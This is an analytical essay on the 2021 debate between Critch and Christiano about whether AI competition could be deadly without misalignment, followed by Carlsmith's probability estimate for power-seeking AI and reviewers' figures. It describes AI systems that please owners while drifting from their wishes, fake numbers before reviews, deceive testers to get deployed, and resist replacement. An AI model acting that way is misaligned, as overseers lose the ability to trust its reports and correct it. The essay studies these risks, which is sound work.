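Shareholders in automated companies would already have a legal claim to the companies' profits, which is the kind of claim other citizens would need. If the companies' AI systems also did what the shareholders wanted, it is hard to see how those systems could kill the shareholders. Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano raised this problem in the comments under Critch's post. The discussion that followed is the most direct test in the 2021 debate of whether competition would be deadly without misaligned AI.

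### Why a loyal company would abandon its owners

Kosoy thought that the disasters in Critch's stories happened for the ordinary reason that the AI systems did not share their owners' goals. She accepted that a world with many AI systems could have problems of its own. Systems that serve different users might ruin something they all depend on. An aligned system might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so it would have to be safe without losing much performance. She suspected that this was impossible in the strictest sense, and that aligned systems would need a significant head start. But she did not think Critch's stories drew attention to either problem.

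Critch asked her to name a decision that showed a system to be badly misaligned with its owner, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system could have made the same decision. He said he had in mind the first of her two problems, loyal systems that harm one another's users. Christiano sided with her. He admitted that the production web story describes few individual decisions, but thought it strongly suggested misalignment.

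*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes companies that each roughly maximize production, but whose true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from their early training. Christiano thought this sounded like a direct statement that the companies were misaligned. In his view, an aligned company would also automate, trade with the web and produce as much as it could, but it would then use its wealth as its shareholders wished. He argued that competition can explain why companies produce and reinvest so much, but not what society does with the proceeds. Competing people also produce a great deal, and most of it eventually becomes something people want.

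Christiano found the ending even harder to explain. If oxygen and food were running out, an aligned system should work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity for its factories. Long before that, an aligned chief executive would have told the board where things were heading. He could think of two explanations. Aligned executives might have handed over to unaligned ones, in which case Kosoy was right. Or they might have had to accept smaller and smaller benefits for people in order to stay competitive. In the second case, he wanted to know why a company could not keep accumulating wealth in much the same way and still let its shareholders decide how to use it.

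Another commenter doubted that companies aim to benefit their shareholders even now, since a higher share price can leave shareholders worse off. A company might raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, by exploiting customers who also own its shares, or by destroying a rival in which its shareholders have also invested. An AI system that pursued only a higher share price could do all three. But this would be a failure of share price as a proxy for what shareholders want, like the proxy failures in the first half of *What failure looks like*. A system that went ahead knowing its owners would hate the result would not be trying to do what they wanted.

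Loyalty to shareholders also does not help people who own no shares. Critch's post cites an example by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in which a man called Bob gets a great business and an AI system with values of its own gets the future. Both prefer this arrangement to the alternatives, and everyone else is worse off. Grace says this outcome requires both a misaligned AI and a person willing to misuse it. Because Bob is not ruined, the example is better evidence of danger to bystanders than to owners.

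### Boards that cancel their meetings

Critch answered Christiano by describing an automated chief executive that starts out closely aligned with its board. At first, the directors hold what he called "alignment check-ins", where their advice keeps its decisions close to their wishes. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it more and more often to act without them, even though it may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it. Critch cited antitrust law as part of the reason, presumably because courts may treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel.

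This seems to be a prisoner's dilemma, since a board could gain customers by cancelling its meetings even if it was sure its rivals would keep theirs. The boards would therefore need an enforced rule.

Christiano replied that this chief executive was simply misaligned. He considered it a textbook case of misalignment when a system keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting further from what the owner really wants. He would expect exactly that if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies used existing methods anyway. Putting himself in the machine's place, he said he would be misaligned if he took your property and would not return it when you asked, and only a daily check that slowed him down could have prevented this. The same would be true if he did good things only when you could check, knowing that his actions would lead to your death. He agreed, however, that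 an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining.

Christiano seems right about the ending of the story. With fewer meetings, even a well-meaning chief executive would make mistakes, like the assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges. It might close a factory that the directors wanted to keep. But it would know without a meeting that they wanted to keep breathing. If they suffocate, either the chief executive did not care or it could not prevent what all the companies were doing together. The second possibility resembles Bostrom's example of severe global warming, and is the one Critch had told Kosoy he meant. It could happen with loyal machines, but only if they could not reach an agreement that would save all their owners.

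### Alignment as a degree

The two men also used the word "aligned" differently. Critch thought that Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no property, whereas he treated it as a matter of degree. He expected researchers to find ways to increase alignment, not to guarantee that it was perfect, and he thought it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as exactly 1. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>, which is almost zero.

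The calculation assumes that each step keeps the same fraction of the alignment left before it, and that lost alignment is never restored. This could describe a long chain of AI systems in which each one trains the next and passes on all its flaws. It does not describe a company that makes a million separate decisions, because an owner who gets 99.99 percent of the possible benefit from each decision also gets 99.99 percent of the total.

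The result also depends on how often the system is corrected. Suppose that a system loses one part in 10,000 of its remaining alignment at each step, and that each meeting with the board restores all of it. With a meeting every 1,000 steps, alignment never falls below about 90 percent. With one every 10,000 steps, it falls to about 37 percent before each correction, and with one every 100,000 steps, to less than 0.01 percent. On these assumptions, Critch is right that a board could lose nearly everything by cancelling meetings, even if the system started out almost perfect.

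A system might also correct itself. Critch mentioned the idea that any system close enough to perfect alignment would move the rest of the way on its own. For example, if a system lost one part in 10,000 of its alignment at each step and then repaired half of its total shortfall, it would stay at about 99.99 percent indefinitely. Critch doubted that many systems would be close enough. He also doubted that anyone could say how close was enough without considering the social setting, including what other parties were demanding.

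Christiano was happy to discuss alignment as a matter of degree, and said that even a single number could not capture how messy it was. But he still objected that the systems in Critch's story could do something much better for their owners, know that they could, and do not care. He would call such systems very misaligned on any scale, and he thought the story was risky precisely to the extent that its systems fit this description.

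### What it costs to care about people

Critch's other main argument was that organisations with no plan for their resources except to acquire more tend to win against those that want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano agreed that this pressure existed but thought it was extremely weak. He said that if the average saver reinvests 99 percent and you reinvest only 95 percent, your share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

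A simple model gives a slightly smaller loss. Suppose that everyone earns the same return, and that wealth grows continuously at a rate proportional to the fraction of income that its owner reinvests. When the average saver's wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the wealth of someone who reinvests 95 percent has grown by a factor of 10,000<sup>0.95/0.99</sup>. As a fraction of its original size, that person's share of the world is then 10,000<sup>(0.95/0.99) − 1</sup>, or about 0.69. The same formula gives the results for people who reinvest less:

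| Income that a humane group reinvests | Its share of the world afterwards, as a percentage of its original share | Growth in its own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 69 percent | about 6,900-fold |
| 90 percent | 43 percent | about 4,300-fold |
| 50 percent | 1 percent | about 105-fold |
| 25 percent | 0.1 percent | about 10-fold |

The top row supports Christiano. The group in that row spends five times as much of its income as the average saver and loses less than a third of its share, while its wealth grows almost 7,000-fold. The bottom row uses his figure for the world's current savings rate. People who kept saving at that rate would become ten times richer but lose almost all their influence. So his claim holds only if humane people are willing to reinvest nearly everything they earn. He thought this would be easy, because a small fraction of their initial wealth could pay for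 a rapidly rising quality of life for everyone.

The result also depends on what the percentages refer to. Suppose caring for people costs a group 5 percent of its total wealth each year, while the average saver spends 1 percent. If average wealth doubles every year, the group keeps about 58 percent of its original share by the time average wealth has grown 10,000-fold, which is close to Christiano's "about half". If average wealth grows by only 10 percent a year, the same growth takes about 97 years, and the group keeps only 2 percent. Fast growth increases what people lose by refusing AI, but here it protects people who use AI and spend some of the proceeds on others, because they bear the cost for fewer years.

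Christiano added that taxes typically transfer far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. Savers might move to countries with low taxes, but he expected that to change the balance even more slowly. He thought wars would typically redistribute wealth much faster. If war was the real danger, he thought it would hardly matter whether managers or engineers lost their jobs first, and he wanted to discuss the treaties that people, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to arrange.

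Critch accepted that supporting people costs very little in the long run, but he disagreed about the early years of a transition with many powerful actors. He thought ruthless organisations could quickly outcompete the rest in those years because their creators had failed to strike a bargain. He also expected coordination itself to be costly. The savings calculation leaves out this cost because it assumes that everyone keeps what they own and earns the same return.

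### A subculture that wants only power

When Christiano asked what advantage these organisations would have, Critch described two competing cultures, A and B. Both have transformative AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture called A′ comes to care more about efficient business than about those values. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. A′ makes A productive enough to threaten B, and by then A's leaders have little power to suppress A′. B responds by letting a similar subculture, B′, develop. Power gradually passes to people who don't care whether humanity survives, and finally they lose control too, perhaps willingly or through carelessness.

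This version answers Kosoy and Christiano's objection more directly than the story about the board does, because the machines do what their users want. But it also shifts the blame to the members of A′, who are themselves misaligned with the rest of humanity, and most of the people they harm never owned the machines.

Christiano asked why A′ would win, since people in B could also invest to gain influence, even if they meant to use it for something kinder. A′ would have an advantage if it used misaligned AI that B refused to use, but Critch had said that A′'s technology was aligned with A′. A′ might also save more, but Christiano had already argued that saving works too slowly. Wei Dai had suggested a third possible advantage, which is that groups with unified values can coordinate better than groups whose members want different things. For example, a researcher and a company that share a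 goal can exchange discoveries freely, whereas parties with different goals may waste time bargaining over access.

Critch said that Dai's idea was probably close to his own. He thought the easiest way for people in B to gain influence would often be to invest in organisations like A′ or copy them. These organisations would then multiply and work well together because they all wanted power. They would also have a reason to convince everyone else that they were harmless.

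Christiano agreed that A′ would have an advantage once B was copying it, but he asked why A′ had been worth copying in the first place. He asked Critch to imagine a widget industry in the United States and another in China. For the production web to overwhelm both countries, he argued, the two industries must cooperate better than the two governments do. But an American company that gave its discoveries to Chinese rivals would lose money, and competitors would drive it out of business. The company would do better to sell its discoveries, which would also benefit the United States. He similarly expected monopolies within the web to charge one another as much as was profitable.

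Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. Economic theory supports him. Suppose one monopoly makes a part and another turns it into a product, both at no cost, and customers would buy 10 units if the product were free and one fewer for each dollar of its price. If each company sets its own price to maximise its own profit, customers pay $7.50 and the companies earn $18.75 between them. If they cooperate, customers pay $5 and the companies earn $25, which they can divide so that both are better off. But customers gain as well, and companies run by humane people could make the same deal, so the example does not show that organisations interested only in power have an advantage.

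Critch also suggested that the parts of a company that become good at bargaining with other companies would tend to be its fastest, simplest and least concerned with human survival. These parts would gradually take over the company, although each step would look good for the company. Christiano's request for a concrete example went largely unanswered. At the end of the exchange, Critch planned to gather the main confusions into a new post, and Christiano was considering writing a summary.

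Without such an example, the story of A′ shows how a ruthless group could spread once it had an advantage, but not that ruthlessness provides one. A small advantage would also take a long time to matter. If A′ made A grow 2 percentage points a year faster than B, A would take roughly 35 years to double its size relative to B. B's leaders would probably notice in that time, unless AI made the process much faster.

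### Leaving the negotiations to the machines

One commenter was puzzled that the automated chief executives did not solve the problem themselves. Several of them, reasoning alike, could each warn their own board about the danger and propose a joint slowdown. They could then approach other companies, many of which would be trying to arrange the same thing. If AI systems are loyal and highly capable, people might not need to invent new bargaining methods in advance.

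Kosoy made a similar objection. As she understood Critch's argument, if any method of alignment reduces performance, competition will push companies to give up alignment unless their systems can make deals to keep it. Systems designed to cooperate can make these deals, as well as other profitable ones that uncooperative systems miss. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to use cooperative systems, and a law against the few that refuse would be fairly easy to pass. Kosoy thought this argument had merit, but she objected that people with loyal, uncooperative systems could ask those systems to design cooperative ones. The systems would even have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if they saw a small chance that their rivals would do the same. It seemed plausible to her that solving alignment for one system and one owner would largely solve cooperation as well, although she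 wanted more research.

Both objections assume that the systems are capable enough to negotiate, and that their owners let them, before the damage is done. The boards in Critch's example have cancelled their meetings to save time, so they may not be listening to the systems. Even a brilliant negotiator needs something to offer and a way to ensure that the other side keeps its word. If antitrust law forbids the agreement, for instance, the systems would have to persuade governments to change the law.

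Another commenter tried to describe how nearly aligned systems could still ruin everyone. In the example, two systems give human values a weight of 0.9 and control of resources a weight of 0.1. Training has taught each system to make its best move given the other's move, and the only stable result is a ruthless contest that leaves the Earth uninhabitable. Such a system will sacrifice one unit of human values whenever it can gain more than nine units of resources, so even a small interest in resources could outweigh its concern for human values if enough resources are at stake.

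The same commenter saw two weaknesses in the example. First, a system that tried to do what a thoughtful person would approve of would not enter such a contest. Second, systems that were bad at bargaining might also be bad at acquiring resources. To win and still ruin everyone, they would have to be good at bargaining over simple goals, such as production, but bad at bargaining over human survival. Critch expected this unevenness because he thought complex goals would be harder to agree on, but avoiding extinction doesn't seem like an especially complex goal.

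### Whether vigilance could be enough

One commenter suspected that the disagreement depended on how hard it would be to check on an automated chief executive. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, a company that skipped the check would start out only slightly misaligned and might be reacting to competition. If the check took a large fraction of the work of training the system, the system would never have been well aligned. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected checks to become much harder as AI improved, and that Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but eventually become too slow for the market.

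On this reading, Critch believes in a kind of safety that depends on constant vigilance. The systems honestly pursue some complicated measure of profit or approval that isn't quite what people want. People keep them in check through close supervision and good institutions, and reduce competitive pressure so that companies can afford both. Christiano thinks fixing the misalignment itself is basically always easier. The commenter treated *Another (outer) alignment failure story* as a counterexample to the first view, because vigilance in that story works only for a while.

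An imagined failure, especially a deliberately pessimistic one, can show that vigilance might not be enough, but not that vigilance usually fails. However, the reading does explain why Critch and Christiano disagreed about the missing meetings. Critch thought the meetings were a useful safeguard that competition had destroyed, while Christiano thought nobody should have trusted the machine without them.

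The reading does not explain the story of A′, in which the danger to people outside A′ comes from what the owners want. If the owners wanted power regardless of the consequences, their supervision would not help, and better alignment would only make their machines do what the owners want more reliably.

### What each side would work on

The argument was partly about how researchers should spend their time. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, posted in November 2020, Critch wrote that teaching AI systems human preferences was not particularly helpful for preventing existential catastrophe. He repeated in the 2021 discussion that technology companies already had strong reasons to make their systems do what they wanted, so he thought one more talented researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries with AI could bargain with and govern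 one another. He recommended research on how several AI systems learn to interact, on fairness and transparency, and on ways to combine many people's preferences. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems obey them.

Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's story do try, and fail. Few people were working on alignment at the time, so a few more could make a large difference, and he thought it would be very hard to expand the field quickly later. He also expected many customers to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job, so commercial incentives might not lead to a safe level of alignment. His argument from the field's small size weakens as companies hire more alignment researchers, but his argument about commercial incentives does not.

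He noticed another tension in Critch's position. Critch had earlier argued that reliability mattered so much in decisions to use a technology that one could roughly treat it as the only factor. Yet the companies in his story adopt less reliable systems because they are more capable, and their shareholders eventually receive nothing. Critch answered that a system only has to be reliable enough. He expected the default standard to be whether the system preserved or increased its owner's competitive advantage, not whether it could take part in an economy that kept people alive. This answer is fairly convincing for a system that puts its risks on other people, but less so for one that stops paying its own shareholders, who would have good reason to demand a higher standard.

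Christiano and Critch disagreed less than the length of their argument suggests. Christiano agreed that people would handle many dangers better, including those from AI, if they could reach mutually beneficial deals more often. Critch said that cooperation was not the whole problem. He described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, and said that solving it required people to be good at both cooperation and alignment. But he thought technical inventions could help people cooperate, such as blockchains, shared digital records that let strangers make contracts that software carries out. Christiano was sceptical of most of the research Critch favoured, and thought it more useful to study how existing people and institutions fail to coordinate.

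Rohin Shah thought that fixing either alignment or coordination would make both Critch's story and Christiano's implausible, though Christiano's title drew attention to alignment and Critch's post to coordination. Shah guessed that additional technical research would do more good on alignment, but thought this mattered less than which subject a person found interesting. Critch agreed enthusiastically that personal interest mattered more. He complained that when he said alignment was not the most valuable thing for the next researcher to study, people heard him telling them to abandon it. Shah answered that he had never heard it that way, but had wanted to correct what he considered a false claim on an important subject. He added that Critch had since convinced him that the ranking was not a very important question.

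Shah's view suggests that competition plays a fairly modest part. If either remedy alone would prevent the disaster, competition is a necessary but not sufficient cause in these stories. Critch's flash war and his story of A′ are harder to fit this pattern, because in both, machines that obeyed their owners could still harm people.

### Later statements

In December 2021 Christiano told Filan, the host of AXRP, that a misaligned AI system might be like an employee who cares only about getting a good performance review. Such an employee can do a lot of useful work but can also fake some numbers if nobody will notice before the review. The employee closely resembles the automated chief executive that keeps its board content. Christiano imagined a world with ten such employees for every human being.

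Christiano thought competition partly explained why people would not dismiss the systems. He argued that no other way of getting work done would be nearly as efficient, so opting out might be a very hard coordination problem. He expected developers to argue that if they stopped, somebody else would do the same thing even worse, unless someone could propose a specific remedy. Critch had made a similar point about boards, but Christiano was still describing systems that did not care about their owners.

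In the same interview he allowed that AI could bring disasters without a failure of alignment. He expected change to become so fast that a war that might have been centuries away could arrive within a few years. People would experience it as a war started by AI, while the AI systems would see it as one of many coordination problems their civilization had faced over what felt to them like generations. He compared blaming AI for such a war to blaming the industrial revolution for nuclear war, which he thought reasonable. But he usually left such dangers aside because he regarded them as problems for that later civilization, and thought that people would come through the change safely only if some AI systems were looking after their interests. His account elaborated on what he had told Critch earlier in the year, that intent alignment would not remove every existential risk.

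The post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* takes up the possibility that he set aside. Its author expects researchers to succeed in making AI systems follow particular people's intentions, and is unsure whether to keep helping them before the consequences are clearer. After a discussion with readers, the author had found no workable solution in their suggestions, but thought humanity could survive if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent systems. The number of owners matters partly because any two could come into conflict, and 5 owners form 10 pairs while 100 form 4,950. Better alignment would not reduce the number of pairs, and might increase it if more people were willing to use powerful AI once they could trust it to obey them.

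## Pressure to deploy as a step in Carlsmith's probability estimate

Carlsmith estimated the danger from AI systems that do not obey their owners, rather than the danger that obedient systems might lead their owners into war. He gave each step of his argument a probability, so readers can work out how much his overall estimate depends on people's willingness to use AI systems that they have reason to doubt.

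### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. A planning system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans for reaching its objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough for it to work out, for example, what it would gain from having more computing power or from stopping people who wanted to switch it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but is not strategically aware, because it models only the board.

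Carlsmith calls unintended behaviour misaligned if it comes from a problem with the system's objectives, not from a mistake or a lack of skill. A program that runs an electricity grid might cut off one of two towns during a storm because its objectives are flawed. This would be misaligned and harmful, but the program would not be trying to gain or keep power over anyone. It would be engaging in misaligned power-seeking if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who came to replace it.

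He does not demand that a system be safe in every possible situation. For his estimate, what matters is whether it would seek power in the situations it actually meets once people are using it. His six premises all refer to the period up to 2070:

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65 percent | 65 percent |
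| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| 3. Systems that would seek power if deployed, but look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that would not seek power | 40 percent | 20.8 percent |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 13.5 percent |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
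| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. He called the numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent with his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent without publishing new figures for the premises. For premise 3 alone to account for the increase, its probability would have had to rise from 40 percent to at least 78.

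### Where competition enters

None of the six premises mentions competition, and none is about deployment alone. Carlsmith bases premise 2 mostly on usefulness rather than rivalry. He uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest ones to make are flammable, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables. Similarly, people who want a machine to run a company or a research programme may end up building one that plans and understands its own position. Even a world government with no rivals would want such machines.

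Competition matters more to the next three premises. Premise 3 requires that a doubtful system look attractive, which depends partly on what a developer would lose by waiting. Under premise 4, Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to start using risky systems, which would pressure the others to do the same or fall behind. Premise 5 depends on whether people can correct the failures. If safe systems cost more or do less than risky ones, a difference researchers call an alignment tax, cautious people will be at a disadvantage in defending themselves against misaligned systems.

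A shorter version of the argument, in an appendix, gives a rough idea of how much incentives affect Carlsmith's estimate. It leaves out premise 2 and lowers premise 3 from 40 to 35 percent, because he expects fewer risky systems to look attractive if nobody has a strong reason to build them. Given his 80 percent probability for premise 2, the two figures are consistent if premise 3 has a probability of about 15 percent without strong incentives (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15 = 35). This calculation is very approximate because his figures are rounded, and it covers all incentives, not only rivalry.

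Because competition affects several premises, small effects on each can combine into a large effect on the total probability. If ending rivalry reduced the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 by a quarter each, the total would fall by more than half, from 5.1 percent to about 2.2 percent.

### Why anyone would deploy a doubtful system

Carlsmith doesn't expect developers to deploy systems that obviously misbehave, because people avoid unsafe products and failures are expensive for the companies that make them. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people wouldn't fly, and nobody would buy a cleaning robot that killed cats. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX led to an estimated $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith worries about systems that are useful, behave well in tests and would seek power in some situation the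 tests did not cover. He identifies four things that could lead people to deploy them: externalities and competition, the number of developers, usefulness and deception.

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $200 billion expects to earn $10 billion from a system that has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the world would be better off without the system. But the company can't lose more than the $200 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $4 billion. It gains $6 billion on average by deploying the system, even if it has no rivals.

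Competition makes the company willing to take more risk. Without rivals, it would deploy the system as long as the chance of disaster was below 5 percent. If waiting would also cost it $15 billion in lost business, it would accept any chance below 12.5 percent. Carlsmith describes how such pressure could escalate, as each developer takes a risk to keep up and gives the others a reason to take a greater one. He points out, however, that drug companies also benefit from being first to market, and that this doesn't mean they are racing to the bottom on safety. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have kept their standards high enough.

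As more developers become able to build APS systems, the chance grows that at least one of them will be careless or overconfident. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize's value. If many developers consider releasing the same kind of system, the first to do so may be the one that has most underestimated the danger. One reviewer, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, thought Carlsmith's comparisons with climate change were misleading because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. This is a fair point as long as such systems remain very expensive to build.

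Carlsmith illustrates how usefulness could overcome people's doubts by imagining genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans. In the laboratory they design vaccines and political strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they don't care about helping people and would take power if it got them more of either. He expects that someone would use them anyway, in a pandemic or to win a senate race. Only the senate race depends on rivalry, because a candidate needs the chimpanzees' advice mainly because the opponent may be getting it. A country in a pandemic would want the vaccine even if it were the only country in the world.

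Deception is the last risk factor. An APS system with long-term goals may have reason to seek deployment, and like the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's 2019 essay, it can probably work out what developers hope to see in tests. Deception affects what developers believe about a system, while competition affects how much risk they will accept. The two can combine, since a developer in a hurry may run fewer tests and so be easier to fool. But Carlsmith does not think deception is necessary, because a system could behave well in every test without pretence and still go wrong when it met something new.

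### The 2016 race model

Three years before the first of the six texts, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a mathematical model of the kind of race that Carlsmith describes. In *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

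A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, each team thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. This changes the runner-up's payoff from (1 − *e*)*s* to about *s* − Δ, which is an improvement only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is greater than *e*, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

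Teams with less information choose different levels of safety. If there are *n* teams and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses *μ*/(*ne*). If each knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)). Safety cannot exceed 1 in either case. The table shows the chance of disaster under these formulas when *μ* is 2. The most capable team possible then starts 2 points ahead of the least capable, and a team gains 1 point by dropping all its precautions.

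| Number of teams and hostility | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

In these examples, more teams and more hostility make disaster more likely. More information does too on average, which is surprising because knowing more usually helps people make better decisions. With more information, teams can see when the race is close, which is when a small cut in safety can decide who wins. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but on average this does not make up for the extra danger in close races.

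An additional team does not always raise the chance of disaster. If *μ* is 1, hostility *e* is only 0.1 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance is about 39 percent with two teams and 37.5 percent with three. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can take more precautions, and with so little hostility the extra rival adds little pressure.

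The model leaves out most of the things that might restrain a real developer, so these percentages are not forecasts. It has no regulators, lawsuits or early failures to learn from, and each team makes only one choice. It also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In Carlsmith's account, a developer that comes fifth can still deploy a dangerous system, so a large number of developers is more worrying than it is in the model. The model's most useful result for his argument may be about the leader's margin. A company with a close rival may take a risk that it would refuse if its lead were secure.

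### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, asked outside reviewers to assess a draft of his report and give their own probabilities. Twelve let it publish their answers, and ten of those gave figures for both premise 3 and premise 4, which together cover the decision to deploy. The third column of figures in the table is a new calculation that uses each reviewer's figures for these two premises and Carlsmith's figures for the other four.

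| Reviewer | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Total with Carlsmith's other figures | Reviewer's own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.1 percent | 30 percent | 0.006 percent | 0.00002 percent |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15 percent | 50 percent | 1.5 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80 percent | 10 percent | 1.6 percent | 2 percent |
| Christian Tarsney | 50 percent | 40 percent | 4.0 percent | 3.5 percent |
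| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40 percent | 65 percent | 5.1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| David Wallace | 30 percent | 95 percent | 5.6 percent | 2 percent |
| Neel Nanda | 70 percent | 63 percent | 8.7 percent | 9 percent |
| Ben Levinstein | 65 percent | 80 percent | 10.3 percent | 12 percent |
| Eli Lifland | 75 percent | 90 percent | 13.3 percent | 30 percent |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75 percent | 90 percent | 13.3 percent | 65 percent |

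Replacing Carlsmith's figures for premises 3 and 4 with those of any reviewer except Thorstad would give a total between 1.5 and 13.3 percent. These reviewers' own totals range much more widely, from 0.4 to 65 percent, so much of their disagreement is about other premises. Even if premises 3 and 4 were certain, Carlsmith's other figures would limit the total to just under 20 percent.

Garfinkel and the software engineer reach nearly the same conclusion for opposite reasons. The engineer thinks safe systems will probably be much harder to build, but expects people to learn from early warnings and prevent very damaging failures. Garfinkel doubts that safe systems will be so hard to build. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he largely agreed with Carlsmith about deployment, persuaded in part by the example of the chimpanzees. He wrote that the reasons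 people might have for using systems they know to be misaligned had changed his views more than any other part of the report.

Garfinkel's doubts were about how naturally power-seeking would arise. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, but no sensible way of making trousers produces a pair that explodes. He thought it an open question where AI that kills everyone falls between these examples. If it is closer to the trousers, even a reckless company under pressure to deploy would be unlikely to release such a system, because it probably wouldn't have built one.

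*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) takes this objection further. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that power is useful for so many goals that advanced AI systems with flawed goals would tend to seek it. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If he is right, premise 3 should be much lower than 40 percent, however strongly companies compete. But his figure of 0.1 percent requires great confidence that the thesis is false, and showing that the arguments for it are inadequate does not justify that confidence.

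Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted both of Carlsmith's figures but expected nearly all deployed misaligned systems to be only subtly misaligned, because developers would have to solve the more basic problems to make a product useful at all. He also thought competition would limit the damage. Amazon and China are both powerful and have goals that many people do not share, but in his view other companies, states and institutions keep them in check. He likewise expected American and Chinese military AI systems to work against each other rather than together against people.

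Carlsmith replied that AI systems could hold one another in check without leaving people any power. He imagined a world full of AI systems that each try to maximize clicks for a different website. None can defeat the others, but humans can no longer compete with any of them. This reply shows that a balance of power might not be enough to keep people in power, but it doesn't show that people would lose their place in that balance. Aschenbrenner put premise 5 at 20 percent, half of Carlsmith's figure.

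Nanda, another reviewer, thought the discussion of deployment focused too much on rational weighing of pros and cons and too little on people's biases. A developer may convince itself that a product is safe after spending years and a fortune on it, even if no rival is close. Lifland, also a reviewer, thought Carlsmith had given too little weight to the number of developers. He also pointed out that someone might deploy a system that did not look attractive, which the premises do not cover.

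Rohin Shah, who was not one of the twelve, estimated the overall probability at 3 percent before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had probably set premise 4 too low and would now put the overall probability at about 4 percent. If he changed nothing else, he must have raised premise 4 by about a third. He considered the remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate tiny compared with how uncertain they both were.

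### How developers have behaved

AI companies have since faced the kind of decision Carlsmith wrote about. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with keeping to authorized tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

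OpenAI cited its own standards as the reason, so this seems to be a real case of unilateral restraint by a company under heavy competitive pressure. It is evidence against the idea that a developer in a race will release any model that is capable enough. It is weaker evidence against Carlsmith's premises, because he already expected developers to hold back systems that failed visibly and was mainly concerned about a system that passes the tests. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions.

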